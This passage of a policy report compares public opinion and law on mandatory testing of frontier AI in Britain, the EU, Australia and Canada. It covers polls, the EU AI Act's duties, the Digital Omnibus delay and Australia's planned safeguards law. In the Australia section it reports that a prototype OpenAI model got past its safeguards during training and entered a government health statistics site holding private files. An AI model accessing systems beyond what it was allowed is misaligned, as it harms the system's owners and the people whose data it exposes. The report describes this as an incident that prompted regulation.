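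According to Constantin, the Guardian also reported that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. This shows that officials were worried, not that any company had threatened to withdraw access, but the worry is reasonable. An engineer might freely tell a visiting scientist that a safeguard fails one time in fifty, but if the scientist's colleague could fine the company for it, a company lawyer would want to review what the engineer shared first.

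In British aviation, one body investigates accidents and another enforces the safety rules, partly so that pilots and airlines will speak frankly to the investigators. AISI could likewise remain a research body while a separate regulator had the power to demand evidence and stop a release. Developers might still suspect the two of sharing files, so the law would have to specify what AISI could pass on.

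If early access is so fragile that creating a regulator would end it, as officials argue, it could also end for other reasons, such as a change of management at a company or a dispute with Washington. Some developers refused access in the institute's first months, and ministers spent part of autumn 2026 trying to keep the access they had. A legal power to require access would give Britain a fallback if companies withdrew it. The best argument for waiting is that AISI now gets more from willing companies than it could get from unwilling ones. This is probably true of companies that cooperate fully, but it is plainly false of any that refuse.

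### MI6's call for testing, and the international route

The day before Reynolds's interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, told the Doha Forum that developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she wanted this evaluation to become an established requirement, as it is in aviation and drug development, and to cover open-weight models.

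The spy chief and Reynolds clearly disagree about how much is wrong with the present arrangement, but it is less clear that she sides with Byrne. Her comparisons point that way, because a drug company can't refuse to let a regulator look at its trial results. But a requirement can come from industry practice or an international agreement as well as from an act of Parliament, and Constantin describes her as wanting testing to become the norm. Her speech gives weight to the view that testing is a security matter, and she has no obvious interest in burdening technology companies.

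Metreweli also compared AISI's £80 million with worldwide spending on AI, which she put at more than £2 trillion a year, or over 25,000 times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, since most of the £2 trillion has nothing to do with safety and AISI is only one of the bodies that test models. But if a testing duty required every frontier model to pass through AISI before release, the institute would need enough staff to test several at once. Otherwise developers would have to queue, and Reynolds's prediction would start to come true.

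The government's alternative is an international agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. A common standard would answer much of Reynolds's objection, because a developer couldn't avoid the test by staying out of Britain. Byrne's committee also wants international action and has asked for evidence on a global convention, so the dispute is about whether Britain should legislate before other countries agree.

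Waiting has drawbacks that neither side can measure well. In April 2026 a model beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and less than eight months later two models had beaten its hardest network. Negotiations between governments rarely move that fast, and the two countries whose companies matter most, the United States and China, are competing with each other. Burnham has not ruled out introducing protections in Britain before the talks conclude, but Reynolds's remarks suggest that these won't include a duty to test frontier models unless ministers change their minds.

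## The European Union: Eurobarometer results and the AI Act

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, roughly the duty that Reynolds rejected for Britain. But developers may run the tests themselves, and no public body has to approve a model before launch. The EU's own polls have mostly asked about regulation in general, so it is hard to tell whether Europeans would be content with this arrangement.

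### How Eurobarometer works

Eurobarometer is a series of opinion surveys that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has run since 1974. Polling companies conduct the interviews, and Commission departments request surveys on the subjects they handle. The Commission's *Digital decade Report 2024* (2024) traces the survey on digital policy back to autumn 2021. The survey has run every spring since 2023.

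The European Commission's *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025) lists the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology as the department that requested it. That department includes the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most powerful models, so a regulator's parent department commissioned the polling on whether people want regulation. However, the report states that its interpretations are the authors' own.

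For a special survey of this kind, interviewers question about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in most member states, about 1,500 in Germany and about 500 in each of the smallest countries. They pick households at random and usually interview people at home, although some interviews are now by video. This produces a probability sample, like NatCen's in Britain, which is better evidence than an opt-in panel. One weakness is that some people may not want to tell an interviewer face to face that they would accept safety risks.

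With around 26,000 interviews, the margin of error for the whole EU is about half a percentage point before weighting. Weighting widens it because each German respondent represents roughly 50 times as many people as each Maltese respondent. For a country with 1,000 interviews, the margin on a result of 80% is about 2.5 points.

The shorter Flash Eurobarometers use other methods. One surveyed 25,904 people online over six days in June 2026, according to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026). A newspaper that cites "a Eurobarometer survey" could mean either kind, but the figures on AI below all come from special surveys.

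### The 80% who want careful regulation

In February and March, interviewers for the 2026 Digital Decade survey asked people which of two approaches to AI they preferred. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) gives the wording of both. Across the EU, 80% thought AI's development should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers faced some constraints, while 15% thought it should go ahead "with as few restrictions as possible, even if this means some safety risks". The remaining 5% or so chose neither or didn't know.

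Belgium is the only country for which the newspaper gives figures on this question. Belgians split 80% to 18%, and the article describes the 18% as higher than the EU average. The 3-point difference is slightly larger than the Belgian figure's margin of error, which is about 2.4 points before weighting. Weighting could widen that margin to 3 points or more.

Summaries of the result have shortened the survey's wording. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) reports that 80% support careful regulation but omits the wording about constraints on developers. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) describes the 15% as favouring development "without restrictions", which is more extreme than the option they chose, "as few restrictions as possible". Someone who thinks the only restriction AI needs is a safety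 test before release might well have picked that option.

The question gives a drawback for each option, which makes it better than a plain agree/disagree item, but the drawbacks are unequal. Careful regulation would put "some constraints" on AI developers, who are a tiny share of the people interviewed, while light regulation would bring safety risks that could affect anyone. Public First's 2024 British poll suggests that the choice of drawback matters a lot, since only 43% chose responsible development when it meant letting countries such as China take the lead.

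People can want both careful regulation and faster AI development. In the same survey, 66% of Belgians wanted the EU and its member states to speed up the development and take-up of AI, so at least 46% must have wanted both.

Most Europeans don't seem to think AI is already doing harm. In the 2026 survey of nine Western countries that Social Europe describes, 35% of people in continental Europe saw AI's effects on society as negative, compared with 46% of Britons and 50% of Americans. If the two samples held similar opinions, at least 45% of Europeans want AI carefully regulated but don't believe it is harming society now.

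Some of the other 2026 results sound closer to oversight than they are:

- 74% wanted the EU to support European companies in developing European-owned AI tools, and 82% wanted less dependence on suppliers outside the EU. Both questions concern who owns the technology, and a European developer can skip a safety test as easily as an American one.
- The Brussels Times reports that 69% of Europeans supported "greater AI control", without giving the question. The figure follows a passage about European ownership and competitiveness, so it may have nothing to do with regulators.
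- 87% thought online manipulation threatened democracy. The European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) lists disinformation, foreign interference, AI-generated content and deepfakes as examples. The Brussels Times turned this into a belief that AI itself is a threat to democracy, which someone worried mainly about Russian propaganda might not share.

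HTN reports that 51% of Europeans thought the EU protected their digital rights well, up from 44% in the 2025 edition. The demand for careful regulation therefore can't come only from people who think the existing rules have failed.

### What the 2025 surveys add

In 2025 the Digital Decade survey dealt less with safety and more with values. In its summary, the Commission stresses the need to align AI with fundamental rights and digital freedoms. More than nine in ten respondents thought public authorities urgently had to protect children online, including from social media's effects on mental health (93%).

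A separate survey on AI at work, which the Commission published in February 2025, asked about particular rules. In the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), 84% agreed that AI requires careful management, and large majorities supported each of five rules for digital technology in the workplace:

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Protecting workers' privacy | 82% |
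| Involving workers in designing and adopting technology | 77% |
| Openness about the use of technology in managing staff | 75% |
| Banning fully automated decisions | 74% |
| Limiting automated monitoring of employees | 72% |

Attitudes toward the technology varied widely between countries. Across the EU, 62% of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively, but national figures ranged from 48% to 86%.

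Although 74% of respondents supported a ban on fully automated decisions, the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that a majority also supported using robots and AI to make decisions at work. Roughly a quarter of respondents, at least, must have held both views. They probably want software to recommend and a person to decide, for example when a warehouse cuts someone's shifts. A company could provide this human oversight of AI in use without testing the software before buying it.

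### No headline question on testing

None of the headline results from these surveys concerns testing before release or an independent AI regulator. The digital questions in the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (spring 2026) cover topics including the protection of users' rights and the removal of harmful content. Eurobarometer is a large series, and a survey on another subject may include a question on testing, but the figures that politicians and journalists quote from it are about regulation in general.

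The 80% can't serve as an estimate of support for mandatory testing, which could be higher or lower. Some of those respondents might have been thinking of privacy rules or of making companies pay for damage, and might not care about testing. Some of the 15% might accept testing as the only rule worth having.

Other evidence still makes majority support likely. In 2023, most people in Deltapoll's French, German and Italian samples agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. Pollsters in Britain have asked about both testing and regulation, and when one has been popular, the other has tended to be too.

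### Surveys that come closer

In April 2025, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, surveyed 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 online in the Netherlands, Denmark, Brazil, Japan, South Africa and the United States. Respondents rated six statements about regulation. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that, overall, they wanted government to decide when AI is safe or unsafe and rejected the idea that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions. The survey found no notable differences between countries.

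This statement comes closer to outside testing than anything in the Eurobarometer headlines, because a government that decides whether AI is safe has to examine it or at least read someone else's examination. The article gives its results in words and charts instead of percentages, and reports that many people were ambivalent about how to regulate. The statement also named government rather than an independent body. In Britain that wording tends to lower support, and if it did the same in the Netherlands, an independent body might have drawn more support.

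People in the AlgoSoc survey also wanted regulation to cover only high-risk AI systems. The EU's AI Act takes the same approach, but it uses "high-risk" as a legal category that excludes general models such as those behind chatbots, which have separate rules. Respondents would have understood the phrase in its everyday sense, and someone who had just read about an AI system breaking into a company's network would surely call that system high-risk.

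The best European evidence on support for regulators is the survey by Sacchi and Buzzelli, which found majorities for an independent authority on generative AI in all 11 countries it covered. Seven of these are in the EU: Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The full sample was 24,493 people, or about 2,200 per country, so the Italian result of around 60% is a clear majority. Sacchi and Buzzelli date the interviews to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another, but both dates are before the 2026 arguments about frontier AI.

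A poll about the social network X gives some idea of how Europeans feel about keeping a product off the market. The poll, conducted in January 2026 for the campaign group People vs Big Tech (2026), covered France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland. Between 60% (Poland) and 78% (Spain) of respondents wanted the EU to take further action if X failed to correct breaches of EU law in time. As a penalty, most of those respondents chose either a ban from the European market or a ban together with fines.

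In Germany, 69% wanted further action and 73% of those chose a penalty that included a ban, which works out to about 50% of all German respondents. The same calculation gives about 52% in France and 41% in Poland. That is a lot of support for banning a service that millions of people use, but it is well below the 88% of British respondents who thought it important that regulators could stop a dangerous AI product. X also has a famous and divisive owner, and the breaches concerned privacy and transparency, so the figures would probably be different for an AI model that had failed a safety test.

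### What makers of high-risk systems must do

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI. It classifies AI as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The second is when the AI is used for one of a list of sensitive purposes, which include hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, border control and identifying people by their faces.

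Before selling such a system, the maker has to complete a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For a company that sells software for sorting job applications, it would go like this:

1. The company identifies what could go wrong, such as the software rejecting qualified older applicants.
2. It sets measures and thresholds in advance, then tests the software against them. The Act requires this testing before the product goes on sale.
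3. It writes technical documentation and sets up a system for managing quality.
4. It checks its own work against the Act's requirements.
5. It signs a declaration that the system complies, attaches the CE mark found on toys and kettles, and enters the system in an EU database.

No outsider has to look at the software at any of these stages. The Act allows makers to assess their own systems for every use on the sensitive list except biometrics, which means identifying or analysing people by their bodies. A maker of biometric systems may also do its own assessment if it has fully followed official European technical standards. If it hasn't, or if the standards don't exist yet, it must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to check products.

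AI inside a regulated product follows that product's rules. Medical device law, for example, already usually requires a notified body to examine software that helps diagnose cancer.

The high-risk rules therefore clearly make testing mandatory, but they do much less to make it independent. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 82% of respondents in Britain supported "mandatory safety testing". A law like this would fit that wording, but it would fall short for anyone who took it to mean testing by someone other than the developer.

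### What developers of the most powerful models must do

General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have their own chapter in the Act. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations:

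operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is six times the threshold.

The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or help with something dangerous. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

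The article that sets out these duties gives no deadline for the testing and doesn't require an outside tester. An explanatory passage at the front of the Act says models should be evaluated, particularly before they first go on the market, with "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. Such passages help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025 as one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

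Under the safety chapter, a developer examines four risks before launch: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model. The developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

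The first exception makes sense for a minor update, since there is little point in repeating a month of biology tests after a change to a chatbot's tone. But it is initially the developer who decides whether the new model is similarly safe. The second exception could become important if many companies launch models at once, because few people outside the companies can run these tests.

The developer also chooses the evaluators, as a company chooses its financial auditor, so an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. The AI Office can read the results and ask questions, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

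### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model for the evaluation, including to the source code. An official panel of scientists can also alert the office to a danger.

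After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses, or won't give access to the model, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

AISI has none of these powers. The EU differs less from Britain on independence. The AI Office is separate from the companies and from national governments, but it is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States. A regulator independent of politicians, like those British respondents rated so highly, could restrict an American model during a trade dispute without asking the negotiators, whereas the AI Office might find that difficult.

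### One launch from start to finish

Suppose an American company that has signed the Code trains the model in the calculation above and launches it in the EU on 1 June 2027.

| When | What happens | Who does it | Does anyone have to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The company realises that training will pass 10²⁵ operations and notifies the Commission within two weeks | Company | No |
| February to May | Tests for the four risks | Company staff | No |
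| April and May | Further tests, unless an exception applies | Outside evaluators that the company appoints | No |
| Late May | Decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Company | Only its own managers |
| By 1 June | A report on the model's risks and safeguards goes to the AI Office | Company | No |
| 1 June | Launch | Company | No |
| Afterwards | Requests for information, evaluation and, if necessary, restriction | AI Office | – |

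The company can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim version. The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it, so the model might go on sale before the Office has finished reading the report.

If the office found on 20 June that the model gave useful help with a biological weapon, the public would already have had access for almost three weeks. The office would then have to gather evidence and put its concerns to the company before the Commission could require a restriction. The company could switch the model off in an afternoon if it agreed with the finding, but a dispute could take much longer.

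If the company had published the model's weights, a recall would remove the model from the official download page but not from people's computers. The Act excuses open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so the company would still have had to test this one before releasing it. The AI Office has the least control over tests at that stage.

If a German firm built the same model into software that decides who gets a loan, it would have to put the software through a conformity assessment, because lending to individuals is on the list of sensitive uses. The firm could carry out the assessment itself. The EU has postponed this rule, so the requirement would not yet apply in June 2027.

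Europe's system therefore combines a legal duty to test with a regulator that can step in later. It does not license frontier models or require anything like the approval a medicine needs before it can be sold. This also matters for Reynolds's warning about losing access to the newest models. The European duty has been fairly light so far, so developers' willingness to launch there is not good evidence of how they would respond to compulsory approval.

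### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, and the Commission argued that applying the rules without them would create legal uncertainty.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises. Parliament approved it in June, and Sacchi and Buzzelli report that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have started to apply. The main changes were:

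- Rules for the list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.
- Rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late.
- AI in machinery no longer falls directly under the Act. Makers follow the machinery sector's own safety law, and the Commission can add requirements on AI to it.
- AI functions that only assist the user or improve a product's performance no longer count automatically as high-risk.
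- The Act now bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards were available, and no later than the two dates above. Parliament and the governments made those dates fixed, which helps companies plan and makes further delay harder. They also restored a requirement that the Commission had tried to drop. If a company decides that its system is not high-risk, although it has a use on the sensitive list, the company must still register it in the EU database. Without the register, people outside the company might never learn of that decision.

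The 16-month delay will reduce protection for longer than 16 months. The rules generally don't apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules began, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment, while an identical tool launched a month later would need one, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

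Greenpeace International, European Digital Rights and People vs Big Tech were among the groups that protested against the package outside the Commission on 17 June. The Brussels Times reports that they fear the changes will favour the large American companies that already dominate the market. Ava Lee, who runs People vs Big Tech, argued that the EU can't claim digital sovereignty while weakening the laws that give it control over technology.

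The first objection is only partly convincing. The Omnibus kept the testing duties for the most powerful models, and American companies make most of those models. The delay mainly helps businesses that sell AI for hiring, lending or education, many of which are European. But some of the largest companies also sell such products, and they can launch more of them before the deadline than small companies can.

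AlgoSoc's researchers had made a broader criticism a year earlier, when the Commission was only discussing simplification. They counted 62 mentions of innovation in the Commission's 25-page plan for European AI, and found that citizens appeared mostly as people who needed training to use the technology. They blamed pressure from the Trump administration and technology companies, and a French and German push for more business-friendly rules.

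A Commission spokesperson responded to critics of the Omnibus by saying that it brought "simpler, innovation-friendly rules" and strengthened protection through the new ban. The ban is a gain for the people it protects, most of them women and children, but it does nothing for people whose loan applications go to an untested system in 2027.

By coincidence, the Commission published its survey showing 80% support for careful regulation the day after Parliament voted for the delay. Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law, dates the publication to 17 June. The results don't show whether EU citizens opposed the delay, because the survey had no question about the Omnibus. Some of the 80% might prefer to wait for proper standards, while others would be annoyed to learn that the rules they thought they had were still more than a year away. A question that described the delay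 and the reason for it would show which group is larger.

### What applied in late 2026

By early December 2026, the EU was enforcing its rules on frontier models before its rules on hiring software:

| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A legal duty since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. |
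| The same duty for models already on the market before August 2025 | Developers have until August 2027 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | In force, with a grace period for existing systems that ended on 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | In force since December 2026 |
| Conformity assessment for hiring, credit and other sensitive uses | Starts in December 2027 |
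| Conformity assessment for AI in regulated products | Starts in August 2028 |

The Commission's powers over frontier models were only four months old. For the first year of the testing duty, developers that ignored it were breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine them, so the arrangement was fairly similar to Britain's voluntary one. Until December 2027, employers in the EU can buy hiring software whose maker has never done the tests that the Act will require.

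Another part of the Digital Omnibus was still under discussion. Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reported on 2 December that the EU wanted to write into law an argument that Meta already relies on to train AI on Europeans' public posts. The change would affect what data companies can use to train a model, but not their duty to test it.

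## Australia and Canada: public opinion and government policy

In 2024, Australia and Canada were each planning a law to require developers to test some AI systems. By the end of 2025, neither government was pursuing its plan. Australia changed course in November 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into a government website, and now intends to require frontier developers to accept independent evaluation. Canada has introduced a bill on chatbots. Researchers in Australia have asked the public about testing and regulators in some detail, while Canadian polls have mostly asked whether governments should regulate AI at all.

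### The Queensland surveys

The University of Queensland and Ready Research ran the first Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) online between 18 January and 5 February 2024. The 1,141 respondents came from a commercial panel, with quotas for age, gender and state. The researchers used a statistical model to predict the answers of each type of person, such as women over 60 with degrees in Tasmania, and then weighted each prediction by that type's share of the population in the census. This corrects for having too few people of some types in the sample, but not for other bias in who joins the panel.

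About nine in ten Australian respondents thought a national body should regulate AI, much as the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates drugs and medical devices. The comparison makes this question more specific than most, though some respondents may just have liked the idea of a familiar, official body. When Public First asked Britons in 2023 about an agency modelled on the medicines regulator, 62% were in favour, so either Australians were much keener or the differences in wording and method had a large effect.

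Respondents also picked what should be the government's top three priorities for AI. Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes came first. At least a quarter chose each of several other options, including auditing models for safety before release. Because respondents had only three choices, many who wanted audits would have left them out, as many Britons may have done in YouGov's 2026 poll.

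*80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024), an article on the survey results, called for stronger government action. The three work on the survey, and their funding came from the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. The survey's list of priorities included both catastrophe and human extinction. In a different survey, by the Tech Policy Design Institute in Canberra, the top priorities were privacy, jobs and workers' rights, and misinformation, according to CFOtech Australia. Such rankings depend heavily on which options the researchers list.

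The next SARA survey had 933 respondents, and the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that nine in ten said certain safeguards would increase their trust in AI, and lists mandatory safety testing for frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. This is the closest any Australian result here comes to measuring demand for independent testing, but like the British question about comfort, it doesn't show how many people want a law requiring such testing.

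### Harder choices

In the 2025 survey, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority accepted even a 50-year delay. A testing law would delay a model by only weeks or months. However, respondents could assume that waiting would reduce the risk by 90%, and no government can promise that a test would do the same.

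Opinion was more divided when the question included benefits. About half of respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The risk was also smaller in this question, so the benefits may not explain the whole difference.

When respondents had to say which worried them more, 74% chose too little regulation and 26% chose too much. People who expected the government to get it about right still had to choose one. On a separate question, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

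The most widely quoted result was that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel argues that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. He puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year, so this would imply 600,000 deaths a year from AI, which is not happening. The figure appears to take a small chance of an enormous catastrophe, which forecasters put at between 2% and 12% by 2100, and spread it over the years until then. Respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot or a driverless car. Their answer shows that they expect high standards, but not how much risk they think frontier models pose.

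Minderoo, a charitable foundation that campaigns for safer AI, asked participants in its *AI attitudes report August 2025* (2025) to score three approaches to regulation out of ten: strict rules "even if it slows down innovation", a balanced approach that protected people and still allowed innovation, and minimal rules that left most decisions to the market. The balanced approach was the clear favourite, but it was also the only one described as protecting people without a drawback.

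Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 Australians for the Minderoo Foundation between 20 and 28 January 2026. When the balanced option was removed, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones, which Minderoo (2026) reports was an increase on its previous survey. Many of the 69% would presumably have chosen the balanced option if it had been available. The options also did not mention testing, which some respondents might consider strict and others balanced.

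Few respondents had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. Most thought the institute and plan could be effective after reading basic information about them, so approval of the institute was mostly a reaction to that information.

### Mandatory guardrails, proposed and dropped

In September 2024 the Australian Government (2024) opened a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. There were ten guardrails, and developers of general-purpose models would have had to follow them too. A company selling software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first would have had to:

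- test the software against set measures before selling it, and keep monitoring it afterwards
- manage its risks and keep records
- make sure a person could step in
- complete a conformity assessment, which the company itself, an outside body or a regulator might carry out

The Australian government's plan would have made testing mandatory but left some of it to developers, much as the EU's AI Act does. The industry minister, Ed Husic, presented the plan as a response to public opinion, saying that Australians wanted stronger protections on AI and that the government had "listened". In the meantime, companies had only a voluntary safety standard.

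The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, argued against the guardrails in August 2025. It feared that badly designed rules would slow innovation, and preferred to rely on laws in areas such as privacy, consumer protection and discrimination. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) describes this as advice not to adopt the guardrails, while The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes it as a call to pause them until the government had worked out which risks existing regulators couldn't handle.

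The Australian Government sided with the commission. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law, with targeted new laws to be added as harms emerged. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government promised protections that were "proportionate, targeted and responsive" and stressed certainty for business.

Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister for technology, gave another reason in May 2026. According to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026), he acknowledged that Australians wanted AI to be safe, but said a single AI regulator made no sense for a technology that would be in every part of the economy. This is a good argument about uses of AI, since a banking regulator knows more about lending than a new AI agency would and can better judge loan software. The argument is weaker for a frontier model, which banks, hospitals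 and criminals can all use, because no existing regulator is responsible for the model itself.

The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported on research in which 64 experts assessed five large-scale threats from AI. The researchers agreed that existing regulators had most AI risks under control, but found inadequate protection against the national-security risks of general-purpose AI. They therefore disputed much less of the government's position than a campaigner for a general AI law would.

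Noetel disputed the economic argument, saying that distrust deters people from using AI more than regulation does. In his survey, only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. But his figures only partly support his argument, because the most common barrier to using AI was privacy (57%), followed by distrust of the companies (32%). Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would not address privacy concerns and might do little to reduce distrust.

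### An institute without powers

The Australian Government (2025) announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. The institute carries out technical assessments, works with similar bodies abroad and publishes research. The Centre for Future Work's *Government light touch regulation* points out that the institute is not a regulator and was not set up by an Act of Parliament. Like Britain's institute, it can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees.

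The institute was also slow to start. Fraser (2026), writing on 22 July, described the appointment of its general manager as recent. Until that appointment, eight months after the announcement, the institute had no permanent head.

On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set out a new direction in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney (Albanese, 2026). He contrasted Australia's choices in the 1980s with those of Thatcher's Britain and Reagan's America, and promised national standards for AI and protection for artists whose work companies use to train it. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes him as saying the aim was to build "Australians' confidence and trust in AI".

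White & Case called the speech a significant shift, but the speech did not bring back the guardrails. Academics at ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, noted that the government had again chosen softer standards over hard regulation. A list of safety priorities followed within days, covering workplace safety, privacy, companies that use personal data to set prices, and a digital duty of care. It did not include a duty to test frontier models.

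### After the OpenAI breach

In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and entered an Australian government health statistics website, including a section with private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent its message to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports.

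The government ordered a rapid review, and Albanese announced the result on 10 November. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that a new law will set standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies will have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls through every stage of development and use
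- notify the government rapidly when something goes wrong

A new regulator will enforce these standards with significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, although one was only to consider mandatory reporting and criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

Testing just before release would not have prevented the June breach, because the model was still in training. Security controls might have stopped it, and the government could have learned of it much sooner under a reporting duty. The breach is therefore a stronger argument for the second and third standards than for independent evaluation, though evaluators with early access might have noticed the model's tendency to get round restrictions.

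The announcement left open the most important details of evaluation: whether it must happen before release, who would choose the evaluator, and whether the regulator could stop a model that did badly. The law could therefore require independent testing without requiring it before release. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said that independent assessment of AI models was important but did not say when it should take place.

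Albanese called Australia "a first mover". Australia would be among the first to give outsiders a right to evaluate every frontier developer's models, but the EU's AI Office can already demand access to the most powerful models.

The plan need not conflict with Charlton's argument, because existing regulators could go on handling AI in banks and hospitals while the new one dealt only with frontier developers. It faces the objection ministers raised in Britain, that companies might withhold their newest models, which may be more likely in Australia because it is a smaller market. But OpenAI is helping to build a huge data centre outside Sydney, so it at least has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government.

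### What Canadian polls have asked

Leger's poll, the best known in Canada, interviewed 1,518 people online between 22 and 25 August 2025. CFJC Today's *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI* (2025) reports that 85% agreed that governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, including 57% who strongly agreed. The statement did not mention testing or a regulator. The Global Government Forum's *Most Canadians want government to regulate AI, poll finds* (2025) adds that people supported regulation for different reasons, so they might not all support the same law.

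The Angus Reid Institute, a polling organisation, asked Canadians to choose between significant government regulation of AI, even if this slowed innovation, and self-regulation by AI companies. Wealth Professional's *Canadians back tougher AI oversight but doubt governments can keep pace* reports that 68% chose government regulation and 16% chose self-regulation. The 68% is 17 points below Leger's result and almost the same as the 69% of Australians who chose strict rules despite the same drawback, though the Australians' alternative was minimal rules, not self-regulation. Canadians also had little confidence that governments could keep up with the technology, so many of those who wanted strong regulation must have doubted that it would work well.

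The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) used a survey of 1,454 people. Each major risk on its list concerned more than 70% of them, including misinformation (81%), loss of privacy (79%) and worsening mental health (78%). The centre concludes that mandatory intervention has democratic legitimacy. This concern suggests that people would welcome some action, but someone worried about teenagers confiding in chatbots might prefer an age limit to a safety test.

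The most direct evidence of support for independent testing is still Deltapoll's 2023 survey, in which a majority of Canadians agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. None of the headline results above measures this support, and neither does the Melbourne and KPMG study, which covered both Canada and Australia.

### From AIDA to a chatbot bill

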